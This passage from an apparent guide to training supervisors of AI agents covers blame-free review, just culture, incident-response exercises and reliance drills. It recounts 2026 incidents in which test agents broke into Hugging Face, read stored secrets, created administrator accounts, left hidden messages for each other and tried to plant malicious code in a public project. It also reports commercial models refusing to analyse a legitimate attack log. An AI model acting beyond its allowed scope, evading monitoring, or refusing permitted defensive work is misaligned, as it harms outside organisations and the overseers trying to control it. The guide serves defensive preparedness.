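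In a rehearsal, the trainer planted the failure and has the recording, so a supervisor can't easily hide that she missed it. She can still hide why, for instance that she never reads prompts of that kind or didn't understand the log. In real work she can also hide the miss itself, and if she does, the trainer loses a near miss that could have become a scenario.

### Why people hide mistakes

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found more drug errors in hospital units whose staff thought highly of the nurse manager. Edmondson had expected well-led units to make fewer. She surveyed the staff of eight units in two hospitals, while trained investigators spent six months looking for errors using patient charts, visits and confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. The correlation between the error rate and ratings of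 the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Edmondson thought units with good managers probably had higher recorded error rates because their staff were more willing to admit errors, not because the managers caused them. The coaching ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but the correlation with errors that also turned up in the charts was 0.31, which could be due to chance. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

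Edmondson studied only eight units and couldn't tell how many errors each one really made. Still, the team that reports the most near misses may only be the most honest, so an employer should be slow to conclude that it is the worst at supervising its agents.

Edmondson later called this climate psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking a basic question. It doesn't mean going easy on people. Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), a study of 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer, describes a wood-staining team that thanked anyone who pointed out drips on a finished part. The team used to respond by looking for a fault to hold against that person.

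Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in how much the teams said they learned from their work, but only 35% when managers outside the teams rated that learning. The lower figure is more trustworthy because team members didn't supply both measurements. Neither figure shows that safety causes learning, since learning well may also make teams feel safer.

### Protection for people who report

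In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

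The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, responded with its own reporting programme, which ran for about a year without result. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this partly to distrust of the FAA, which pilots believed had manipulated the data in an earlier study of near collisions. In 1976, the FAA therefore handed the work to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Analysts at the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) remove names from the reports and may not also work for the FAA or an airline.

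The protection has limits, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has found no other violation by the same person in the previous five years.
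- The person sent NASA a written report within ten days.

The FAA also can't use the report as evidence unless it concerns a crime or an accident, though it can act on what it learns from other sources. Originally, the waiver covered everyone involved in a reported incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA tried to abolish what he called "blanket immunity", but pilots' organisations objected and he settled for a compromise.

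ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Many people evidently trust it. But we can't tell from this growth how much immunity contributes, because nobody ran a comparable system without immunity and air traffic also grew.

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made civil aviation reports confidential, protected people from prosecution based on their own reports, and made it illegal not to report. Over the next two years, reports about flight operations rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The requirement to report may explain some or all of the rise, and the figures don't show whether flying became safer.

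A training programme can copy NASA's independence at little cost by choosing a trainer who doesn't manage the supervisors or write their performance reviews.

### Rank in the debrief

Fighter squadrons deal with a different fear, that of criticising a superior. In the US Air Force, rank doesn't count during a debrief. In *The Art of the Debrief*, Colonel Todd Dyer writes that one of the most junior airmen should be able to tell a colonel he made a mistake. Before the discussion, everyone reviews their own recording alone. Whoever planned the mission then leads the discussion, even if others in the room outrank them.

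*The Fighter Pilot Debrief* (Roth and Gogalniceanu, 2026) adds that leaders should criticize themselves without holding back. Other team members then tend to bring up their own mistakes that nobody else might have noticed.

Leaders behave this way by custom, and neither article measures whether it leads to more admissions in debriefs or better flying. Edmondson's hospital results make a benefit plausible, because openness there depended so much on the manager. A trainer loses nothing by starting with a mistake of her own, such as an ambiguous line in the scenario's brief. Suspending rank may be harder in an office, where a clerk who corrects her manager may soon have a salary review with him.

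### When people don't know they made a mistake

Honest people can be badly wrong about how well they did. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis et al., 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure. Of 20 comparisons, 13 found little or no relationship, or an inverse one, and seven found a positive one. In several studies, the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones assessed themselves least accurately.

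Rating a task just finished may be easier than rating one's competence as a doctor, but the programmers in the baseline studies were still confident right after missing a defect. Supervisors who assess themselves need something to compare their judgement with.

For some purposes, a recording may be enough without an instructor. Boet and colleagues (2011), in *Looking in the Mirror*, put 50 trainee anaesthetists through a simulated crisis. Half then reviewed their own video alone, and the other half had a debrief with an instructor. Both groups showed better non-technical skills in a second crisis, with no significant difference between them. Boet and colleagues (2013), in *Within-Team Debriefing Versus Instructor-Led Debriefing for Simulation-Based Education*, got a similar result with 40 operating-room teams of three.

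Neither trial had a group without any debrief, so practice alone may explain the improvement, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. The results also don't fit well with the meta-analysis summarised by QIC-WD, in which individuals did better with an expert. The kind of task probably matters. In a simulated crisis, the trainee knows that the patient is in trouble and can watch herself respond. A supervisor watching a video of herself approving a deletion would see nothing unusual unless she already knew that the backup was empty. She could lead her own debrief only if somebody gave her the correct answers.

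People also learn from reviewing their successes. *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) compared two groups of soldiers who did navigation exercises on successive days. After each day, one group reviewed only its failures, while the other also reviewed its successes and improved more. At the start, soldiers in both groups explained their failures more fully than their successes, which suggests that people seldom ask why something went well.

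The researchers compared existing groups instead of assigning soldiers to groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the result supports reviewing correct refusals as well. Without a review, a supervisor who refused prompt 7 only because of the file's size might never learn to check the backups. Reviewing good decisions also makes bad ones easier to discuss.

Another method is error management training, in which learners explore a task with little guidance and the trainer tells them in advance that they will make mistakes and should learn from them. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. People trained this way scored on average 0.44 standard deviations higher than people whose training didn't encourage errors.

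The advantage was 0.20 on tasks like those in training, but 0.80 on tasks that required a new approach. That is promising for supervisors because their next real failure will probably differ from anything they rehearsed. But much of this research taught people to use software, where a wrong command usually has a visible result. A supervisor who approves a bad deletion may see nothing wrong for weeks, so the trainer has to make the consequences visible during the rehearsal.

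### Does blame-free review excuse negligence?

An employer may object that people will stop being careful if nobody is punished for mistakes. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a report by the Global Aviation Information Network, an international group of airlines, regulators and unions, quotes both sides. Punishment gives people an extra reason to think before acting, but it can't deter someone who doesn't realise they are taking a risk.

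Whether a threat helps depends on the mistake. It won't help a supervisor who looks at 21 files and fails to notice that they are empty. It might deter one who approves prompts without reading them because reading is tedious, but it would also teach her never to mention the habit.

The report advocates a just culture, in which people can report mistakes safely but know which behaviour remains punishable, and rejects both blanket punishment and blanket amnesty. It distinguishes human error, negligence, recklessness and deliberate violation. Three categories cover most cases involving supervisors of agents.

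| Behaviour | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | She checks for a newer backup but doesn't notice that it is empty | More practice or a clearer display |
| Risky habit | She approves familiar-looking deletions unread, as her colleagues do | Coaching, and a look at why the team works that way |
| Recklessness | She knows that no backup exists and approves the deletion anyway to finish early | Discipline |

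The outcome shouldn't decide the category. A supervisor who approves prompt 7 without reading it does the same thing whether she is in the sound version of the bookshop scenario, where the backups are fine, or the version where they are empty. Punishing her only when the backups are empty would punish bad luck and ignore the same habit when they are fine.

The report recommends separating honest error from negligence with the substitution test, one step in a longer decision tree by the psychologist James Reason. Colleagues ask whether an equally competent and motivated person could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the individual makes little sense. In Anthropic's experiment, more than five testers in six approved the dangerous command, so a supervisor who did the same would probably pass the test. The test doesn't settle cases where everyone shares a bad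 habit, because every colleague would pass. The employer then has to deal with the habit in the whole team.

Reason writes in the foreword that aviation organisations judge only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable, but he calls this a general indication and gives no data. *Procedural justice for all*, a survey of aircraft engineers in Norway, Portugal and Sweden, notes a lack of studies on whether aviation staff consider such policies fair.

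Sometimes the supervisor had no realistic chance of preventing the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people in automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little control over. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because their taking the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both emphasised the operators' errors over the design of the systems they were using.

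Elish argues from case studies, so she can't say how often this happens, and operators do sometimes make avoidable mistakes. But it could easily happen to people who supervise agents. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, too little time for anyone watching its log to stop it. If every debrief ends with something for the supervisor to change, she will learn that every failure is her fault. When she and the trainer can't find a moment when she could have noticed the problem and acted, they should attribute the failure to the agent's permissions or the screen, not to her.

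### When employers or courts want the records

An employer can promise not to punish people for what they admit in a debrief, but it can't promise that a court won't. In 1998, a Delta airliner at Amsterdam abandoned its take-off when the pilots saw another jet under tow across the runway. Prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Incident reports from controllers still fell by half, according to Moxon, a journalist writing for FlightGlobal. This is a single case, but the prosecution apparently discouraged reporting even without a penalty.

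Denmark had to change the law to protect people who file reports, and the protection has limits. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that investigators at the air traffic service may tell management who filed a report if it reveals gross negligence, substance abuse or a loss of competence. The law gives no immunity for gross negligence or substance abuse. If the problem is competence, the employer can retrain the person or remove them from the job, but not as a punishment. Breaking the confidentiality rules is an offence.

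Generally, no such law protects supervisors of agents. If an agent causes serious harm, a lawyer for the victims may ask for the supervisor's rehearsal records. A note that she missed three similar failures while rehearsing could hurt both her and her employer. The employer could also use the records against her by arguing that it trained her properly, so the fault was hers.

The trainer can reduce the risk by deleting recordings after each debrief under a written schedule and keeping only a short note of the conclusions, without names where possible. But deleting records when a lawsuit is already likely can bring legal penalties, so the employer needs legal advice before the first session. The trainer shouldn't promise confidentiality that the employer can't guarantee.

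An employer may also need evidence that its supervisors are competent, as the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems. It can get that evidence from a separate test, announced as a test. If every rehearsal might also count as a test, supervisors will have good reason to hide the weaknesses that rehearsals are meant to reveal.

### A protocol for self-critique

The protocol fits into the longer rehearsal sessions. The written part takes about two minutes, which can come out of the five set aside for a second attempt.

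1. **Explain the rules.** Before the first rehearsal, the trainer tells the supervisor what the system records, who can see it, when the trainer deletes it, and which behaviour the protection doesn't cover.
2. **Write a private self-rating.** The supervisor writes down how many of her decisions she thinks were right, which one she is least sure of, and what she left unchecked. She does this before she sees the recording or learns the result. In the bookshop scenario, that means after prompt 10 but before the database fails.
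3. **Compare it with the recording.** She goes through the recording and corrects her own sheet, while the trainer stays quiet. If she doesn't find the planted failure, the trainer then points it out.
4. **Discuss the difference.** The trainer begins with anything that was wrong with the scenario. They discuss one good decision as well as the main mistake, and ask whether she misread the situation, chose badly or made a slip in carrying out the right choice. They also ask whether a competent colleague would have done the same.
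5. **Keep the scores separate.** Scores from rehearsals and live drills stay with the trainer and play no part in pay, promotion or discipline. Managers see results for the whole group, provided it is large enough that nobody can work out who scored what.

The supervisor keeps her self-critique sheet and decides how much of it to share. If the trainer collected it, she might write what she thought the trainer wanted to read. She still answers the trainer's usual question about what she remembers seeing.

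After several months, a supervisor can see from the sheets how far to trust her own judgement. Suppose she claimed in each of ten sessions that she had judged all six actions correctly, but the recordings confirmed this for only six of the sessions. She would then know that feeling sure isn't a good enough reason to skip a check.

None of the studies tested these steps together. An employer with enough supervisors could have half of them fill in the sheet, then compare the two groups' later catch rates and false alarm rates.

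A trainer who finds that a supervisor keeps missing dangerous failures can't keep it to herself. Rules set in advance should require the trainer to recommend more practice and a separate competence test, and should limit the supervisor to low-risk work until she passes. The supervisor's manager will learn that she needs the test, but not what she said in the debriefs. A supervisor may still experience this as a punishment, so the employer should keep her pay unchanged in the meantime.

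## Rehearsing the response to a serious incident

If a supervisor fails to catch a harmful deletion, or the agent never asks for approval, other people have to notice the damage, stop the agent, confirm that every copy has stopped, preserve the evidence, tell whoever was harmed and decide when the agent may run again. The supervisor can't practise this response alone, because the work passes between people who may never have worked together, such as an engineer on call at the weekend, a manager who can halt a project, a lawyer and somebody at another company.

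Two incidents in July 2026 have timelines detailed enough to use in rehearsals. In both, agents taking a test of hacking skill went on to act against real organisations.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for material that would help them with their test. The sequence below comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), with times in UTC.

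| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of a shared server. OpenAI takes the server offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
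| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents take the first data from Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it, without knowing whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises a new alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face |
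| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work with the family of models behind most of the attack |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version from that family and shuts it down |

Monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but nobody stopped the agents. OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the company concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The responders may have let the test run because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so the alert may have seemed explained once they knew where it came from.

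The restart on 7 July was another missed chance. OpenAI had closed the route it knew about, and three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed on 6 July, so the repair would have looked sound. The agents found another route within about a day of the restart. The people in charge of incident response also didn't yet realise that agents were leaving messages for one another, although another team at the company had seen this in late May.

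Preserved evidence helped responders quickly once they began looking in the right place. They found Hugging Face credentials in files saved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and had found the same account. Until then, the two companies had been investigating the same incident, each from its own side, although they had been in touch about it.

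In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first stop, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these were for the monitoring tool, so a response team should have a second way to check what its monitoring shows.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, stopped its agents much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test that its staff ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project, which a maintainer refused.

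On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team running the test began reading the agent's log within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI declared an incident, and within an hour of the alert it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. Over the following hours and days, it used automatic scanning and expert reading to search all 122 runs for similar behaviour.

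AISI acknowledges that general security monitoring caught the activity after the fact, and that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked it sooner. The fast stop also came too late to prevent the attempt on the software project, where a stranger's judgement prevented harm.

The comparison with OpenAI isn't entirely fair, because AISI had to stop one test on machines kept apart from its other systems, while OpenAI had to search a large research environment in which agents had already gained administrator rights. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also warns that these incidents came from different control failures, so treating them as one would lead to the wrong remedy. But the order in which people acted does seem to have mattered. AISI stopped everything before investigating, whereas OpenAI's staff investigated the 27 June alert and let the test continue.

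### Four measures

These timelines suggest four measures that an organisation can take in an exercise and compare from one to the next.

| Measure | Runs from | Runs to | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The first harmful act | The alert that leads to a response | 8 days 7 hours | Up to about 3 days |
| Time to stop | That alert | The first stop | 5 hours 34 minutes | Less than 1 hour, for all runs |
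| Time to confirm | The first stop | Proof that every copy has stopped | About 10 days | Less than 1 hour after the alert for this test, though the search for similar cases took longer |
| Time to notify | That alert | The affected organisation hears of it | 1 day | 7 days at most |

The measured response time depends heavily on the event from which it is counted. If the count starts at the alert of 27 June, OpenAI took eight days to take the compromised server offline and 22 days to begin stopping the test permanently. An organisation should choose the starting points before an exercise and record every alert that people saw and dismissed.

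Time to confirm is the easiest measure to overlook. On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that the whole model family had been shut down, but one version remained until 29 July, so the report was wrong for six days. Someone other than the person who gave the stop order should check any report that a system has stopped.

An organisation can notify those affected before its investigation is complete. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) while it was still working out whether the attack had affected customers, and advised them to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents were later found to have accessed the contents of only five customer datasets. Waiting for that finding would have delayed the advice. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, at some point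 before publishing its report on 4 August, so the table gives only an upper limit.

OpenAI has since set a standard that an exercise can test. After a severe alert, its teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Knowing that the alert came from a hacking test wouldn't be a reason to let the activity continue. The company is also building tools that can halt a test across all its systems, and is working on automatic shutdown if nobody responds. The pause rule will cause some needless pauses, so exercises should also include harmless alerts to measure how often teams stop sound work.

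OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but it is the company's own reconstruction. An early alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

### Talking it through and shutting it down

In a discussion exercise, usually called a tabletop, the people who would respond sit together while a facilitator feeds them a developing story and asks what they would do. Nobody touches a computer. In a functional exercise, they do the work itself, paging the on-call engineer, shutting down systems and checking the result. (Emergency planners sometimes call this a full-scale exercise, and use "functional" for one in which part of the response is simulated.)

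| What the organisation wants to know | Tabletop | Functional exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop, and whether they know it | Reveals it well | Reveals it, if nobody prompts them |
| Whether a manager would halt valuable work | Weak evidence, because nothing is at stake | Better evidence, if the stop costs something |
| Whether the stop control reaches every copy | Can't show it | Shows it directly |
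| How long each step takes | Estimates only | Measures it |
| Whom to tell, and in what words | Reveals it well | Only if somebody plays the outside organisation |
| How to handle a disaster too large to stage | Can explore it | Can't |

A tabletop exercise could have exposed the weakness of 27 June, because the facilitator would only have had to ask who had the authority to stop a test and what would make them use it. It would probably have missed the forgotten model version, because someone would have said "we shut down the whole family" and the discussion would have moved on.

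Hugging Face met another problem that discussion is unlikely to reveal. Its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log with commercial AI models, but the models refused because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff switched to an open model on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face advises others to choose and vet such a model in advance. In a functional exercise, the team can test whether the model will analyse a realistic log.

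Stop controls can fail too, so a company has to test its own to know whether they work. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware) mentions a start-up that had to pause testing after its "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

Functional exercises also miss some problems. The harmless program that stands in for the agent will stop when told to, but a real agent may have left things behind. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. A trainer can plant a few such leftovers, but only the kinds she has thought of. People who know the date of the exercise will also be at their desks, whereas both the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's alert of 19 July fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches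 a responder within minutes on any day. At least one exercise should therefore test whether anyone responds on a weekend.

### What is known from exercises so far

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. According to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia, working through an attack on a system that used AI. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for sharing information. It gives the aims of both exercises and the scenario for the first, but no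 findings about how well the participants did.

OpenAI said in October 2026 that it "conducts preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss and work through possible scenarios. The wording suggests tabletop exercises, and the statement included no results. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*. Much of the industry's planning reportedly concerns how to brief Congress after a disaster, which requires different skills from stopping an agent.

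The research institute RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control collects players' views on what governments would need, drawn from 26 discussion games held between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios, including a surprise cyberattack and trouble in European energy supplies. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" covers seven two-hour games in which players acting as US policymakers faced a foreign campaign that exploited public anger about AI. The players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond. RAND recommends response playbooks and clearer rules about who has authority over what.

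OpenAI and Hugging Face had the same difficulty with attribution in July, on a smaller scale, which makes the RAND finding more believable. But the games only record players' opinions and difficulties in a discussion. They don't show that people who played would respond faster to a real incident, and neither CISA nor OpenAI has offered evidence that its own exercises speed up responses.

Other fields have held emergency exercises for decades. Nuclear power plants in the United States must hold a major one every two years. Federal evaluators watch these exercises and can judge whether staff carry out the plan. It is much harder to establish whether the exercises improve the response to real accidents, because serious accidents are rare.

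In October 2016, British officials spent three days responding to a simulated influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The resulting report concluded that the country wasn't adequately prepared for a severe one, but many of its recommendations were still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. An exercise that exposes a missing stop control likewise does no good until somebody builds one, so each finding needs an owner, a deadline and a repeat test.

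### How an exercise can do harm

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, displayed a large Soviet missile attack. A practice scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and the alarm ended only after officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. NORAD later moved such testing to a separate site.

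In 1979, simulated data entered a real system. AISI's 2026 test carried the opposite risk, that agents working in a simulation would act on real systems. The network the agents were supposed to attack was simulated, but AISI had deliberately left the internet connection live so that they could download tools. AISI can't yet say how far the agents believed that the whole scenario was fictional. Anthropic disclosed a related problem on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests had been wrongly configured.

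AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and it concludes that containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing to stay inside. Those running a response exercise can go further, because they are testing people and don't need a capable agent at all. The following precautions would cover most cases:

- Use a scripted stand-in for the agent. A program that writes one line a minute to a log is enough for practice in stopping it.
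- Keep real passwords, customer records and outside connections out of the exercise environment. That includes indirect connections through services shared with live systems. Somebody who didn't build the environment should try to get out of it before the exercise begins.
- Label every exercise alert and message as such, and agree on a phrase that means "this is real, stop the exercise".
- Have a few people watch the real systems throughout and take no part. They need a source of information that the exercise can't affect, as NORAD's officers had.
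- Warn outsiders who might see the activity, such as the cloud provider.
- Practise on copies first. Before shutting down a live system, write down how to restart it, set a time limit and name one person who can call the exercise off.
- Afterwards, delete the planted accounts and files, and check that no exercise data remains in the live records.

The labels make an exercise less realistic, since people who know an alert is practice may react differently. Losing some realism is better than causing a false alarm that spreads to other organisations.

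### Two exercises for the bookshop

A small organisation can do this too. Suppose the invented bookshop uses its agent for three jobs, which are clearing storage, answering customers and paying invoices. It begins with a 90-minute tabletop for the manager, the on-call engineer, the clerk who supervises the invoices and whoever gives the company legal advice. In the story, a supplier rings to say that it has received other suppliers' bank details. The facilitator then hands out five cards, each based on something that happened at OpenAI or Hugging Face in 2026:

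1. The monitoring has raised an alert, but a colleague says it comes from a routine test.
2. Another team noticed something odd two weeks ago and didn't pass it on.
3. A customer asks whether her data is safe, and nobody knows yet.
4. The engineer reports that the agent has stopped everywhere.
5. The known fault is repaired, and the sales director wants the agent back by Monday.

For each decision, the group has to say who makes it and what that person would need to see first. At card 4, for example, somebody should ask how the engineer knows.

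A few weeks later, the same people hold a functional exercise on copies of the three systems. The trainer runs a harmless stand-in on each copy and a fourth on a machine that, in the scenario, an employee set up for a trial and forgot.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | A stand-in sends invented bank details to a dummy address inside the exercise |
| 10:20 | An alert reaches the engineer |
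| 10:32 | She stops the first stand-in |
| 10:45 | The team announces that everything has stopped |
| 11:25 | She finds the fourth stand-in still writing to its log |
| 11:40 | The manager phones the colleague who plays the supplier |

The bookshop took 20 minutes to detect the problem and 12 to stop the first stand-in, but it took another 53 to confirm that all four had stopped. For 40 of those 53 minutes, its all-clear was wrong. The supplier heard about the incident 80 minutes after the alert. In the debrief, the team traces the delay to not having a list of the places where the agent runs. It makes the list, gives all the agent's copies credentials that one person can revoke at once, and repeats the exercise with the forgotten copy in a different place.

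The exercise should end with the team deciding whether to restart the agent, and the team shouldn't aim to decide quickly. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after taking the compromised server offline, and agents were on the internet again by the following midnight. Before a restart, the bookshop could require that the team knows the cause, that somebody has tried to defeat the repair, that a supervisor will watch the agent closely for its first few days, and that the person who signs the restart doesn't gain from it. In this scenario the team should refuse to restart it, because it has repaired the fault in the invoices but hasn't yet looked at what the forgotten copy did.

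## Testing whether the training worked and whether it lasts

After a few months of rehearsals, most supervisors will score better in the simulator than they did at the baseline. That doesn't show that they would stop more failures at work. By then they know where the simulated screens hide the evidence, they expect a failure in most sessions, and they have seen many of the trainer's ideas. Three harder tests give a better answer:

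- **New failures.** The trainer plants kinds of mistake that never came up in training.
- **Live drills.** The failure appears unannounced in the supervisor's real work, with the harmful effect disabled.
- **Later repeats.** The trainer gives tests of the same difficulty again after several months.

New failures can be similar to those in the training or very different from them. Suppose the supervisor from the bookshop debrief has learned to check a backup's size before approving a deletion.

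| Planted failure in the test | What it shares with her training | What a catch would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks to delete payroll records whose backup is empty | The same fault in a new story | She has kept the habit of checking the size |
| The backup is complete, but the agent asks to delete the only key that can decrypt it | The same function with a new fault | She asks whether the company could really restore the data |
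| The agent gives an outside contractor access to the archive | Only the workplace | She also examines kinds of action she never rehearsed |

She may well catch the first and miss the third, because people in the spacecraft experiments became more wary only of the kind of failure they had already encountered.

If a supervisor rehearses every two weeks, repeating the test after six months measures the effect of continued rehearsal, not how long the skill lasts without practice. To measure that, the employer has to pause rehearsals for some randomly chosen supervisors and give them another safeguard in the meantime.

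### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a test for people who take advice from AI. They call someone over-reliant if she tries to follow an AI's advice on a problem that she would solve better by herself. A reliance drill deliberately makes the AI worse and checks whether she follows it anyway. It has five steps:

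1. **Decide how to impair the AI.** The mistake has to matter without being obvious. The investigator can edit the AI's output by hand or instruct the model to mislead the user.
2. **Assess the risk.** The investigator decides whether the drill can safely take place in real work.
3. **Run the drill.** Users who reject the mistake pass.
4. **Look for harm.** The investigator repairs any damage and debriefs the users.
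5. **Correct the user.** Someone who fails gets a warning first, and a course if she goes on failing. If many people fail, the organisation changes the work itself, for instance by adding safeguards or withdrawing the AI.

The main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients. Each drill puts a small medical error in a draft, and the email system blocks sending while the drill lasts. About one draft in a thousand is a drill, so a doctor with 20 drafts a day would face one about every ten weeks.

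In the risk check, the investigator weighs realism against safety. A drill is most realistic when it interrupts normal work without notice, and safest in a separate test environment. The choice depends on how confident the investigator is that they can stop the drill before it does damage. Hunter and colleagues say investigators should be less confident when time is short, decisions are open-ended or irreversible, or there are few fail-safes. In a hospital, a manager could time drills to avoid real emergencies, and some doctors could have the right to suspend a drill. For nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

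They also list less obvious harms. Staff may become anxious if they feel someone could trick them at any moment. They may overcorrect and reject good advice, or switch to an AI system their employer doesn't monitor.

A model told to mislead its user could do real damage if it also has permission to delete files. It is safer to change only what the supervisor sees, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and to discard her answer so that approving a planted deletion has no effect. Whether she approves or refuses, the software should tell her at once that it was a drill, so that she doesn't wake the on-call engineer over a deletion she refused.

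The definition of over-reliance is hard to apply because it depends on what the person would have done alone. Suppose a supervisor approves the deletion of a file because its backup looks sound, but the backup is corrupt. If she couldn't have recognised the corruption herself, she needs to learn about backups, and telling her to rely less on the agent wouldn't help. To check whether she could have, the trainer can later give her a similar backup to judge without the agent's recommendation.

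Hunter and colleagues outline a trial but report no results. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, another would use it, and a third would use AI and also face one or two drills followed by feedback. Nobody appears to have published such a trial since. Even a positive result would not show whether the benefit lasts beyond that hour.

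### The warning from simulated phishing

Companies have run similar drills for years by sending their staff fake scam emails. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. Hunter and colleagues suggest that businesses could sell reliance drills in much the same way.

The research on fake phishing emails is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation in California. The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups and sent each employee one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups who clicked saw a training page, which gave either general advice or advice about that email, as either a text to read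 or an exercise to work through.

The trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. With so many people, chance is unlikely to explain this difference, but it is much smaller than the differences between emails. A fake message about the recipient's Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about a new vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. The gap was the same in the control group, which had no training pages. A company that sent the vacation email before a course and the password email after it could therefore report a large improvement even if the course taught nothing.

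Ho and colleagues offer two reasons for the small benefit. In a typical month only about a tenth of the staff clicked, so everyone else saw no training. Those who saw it mostly ignored it. More than half of the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24% of all visits.

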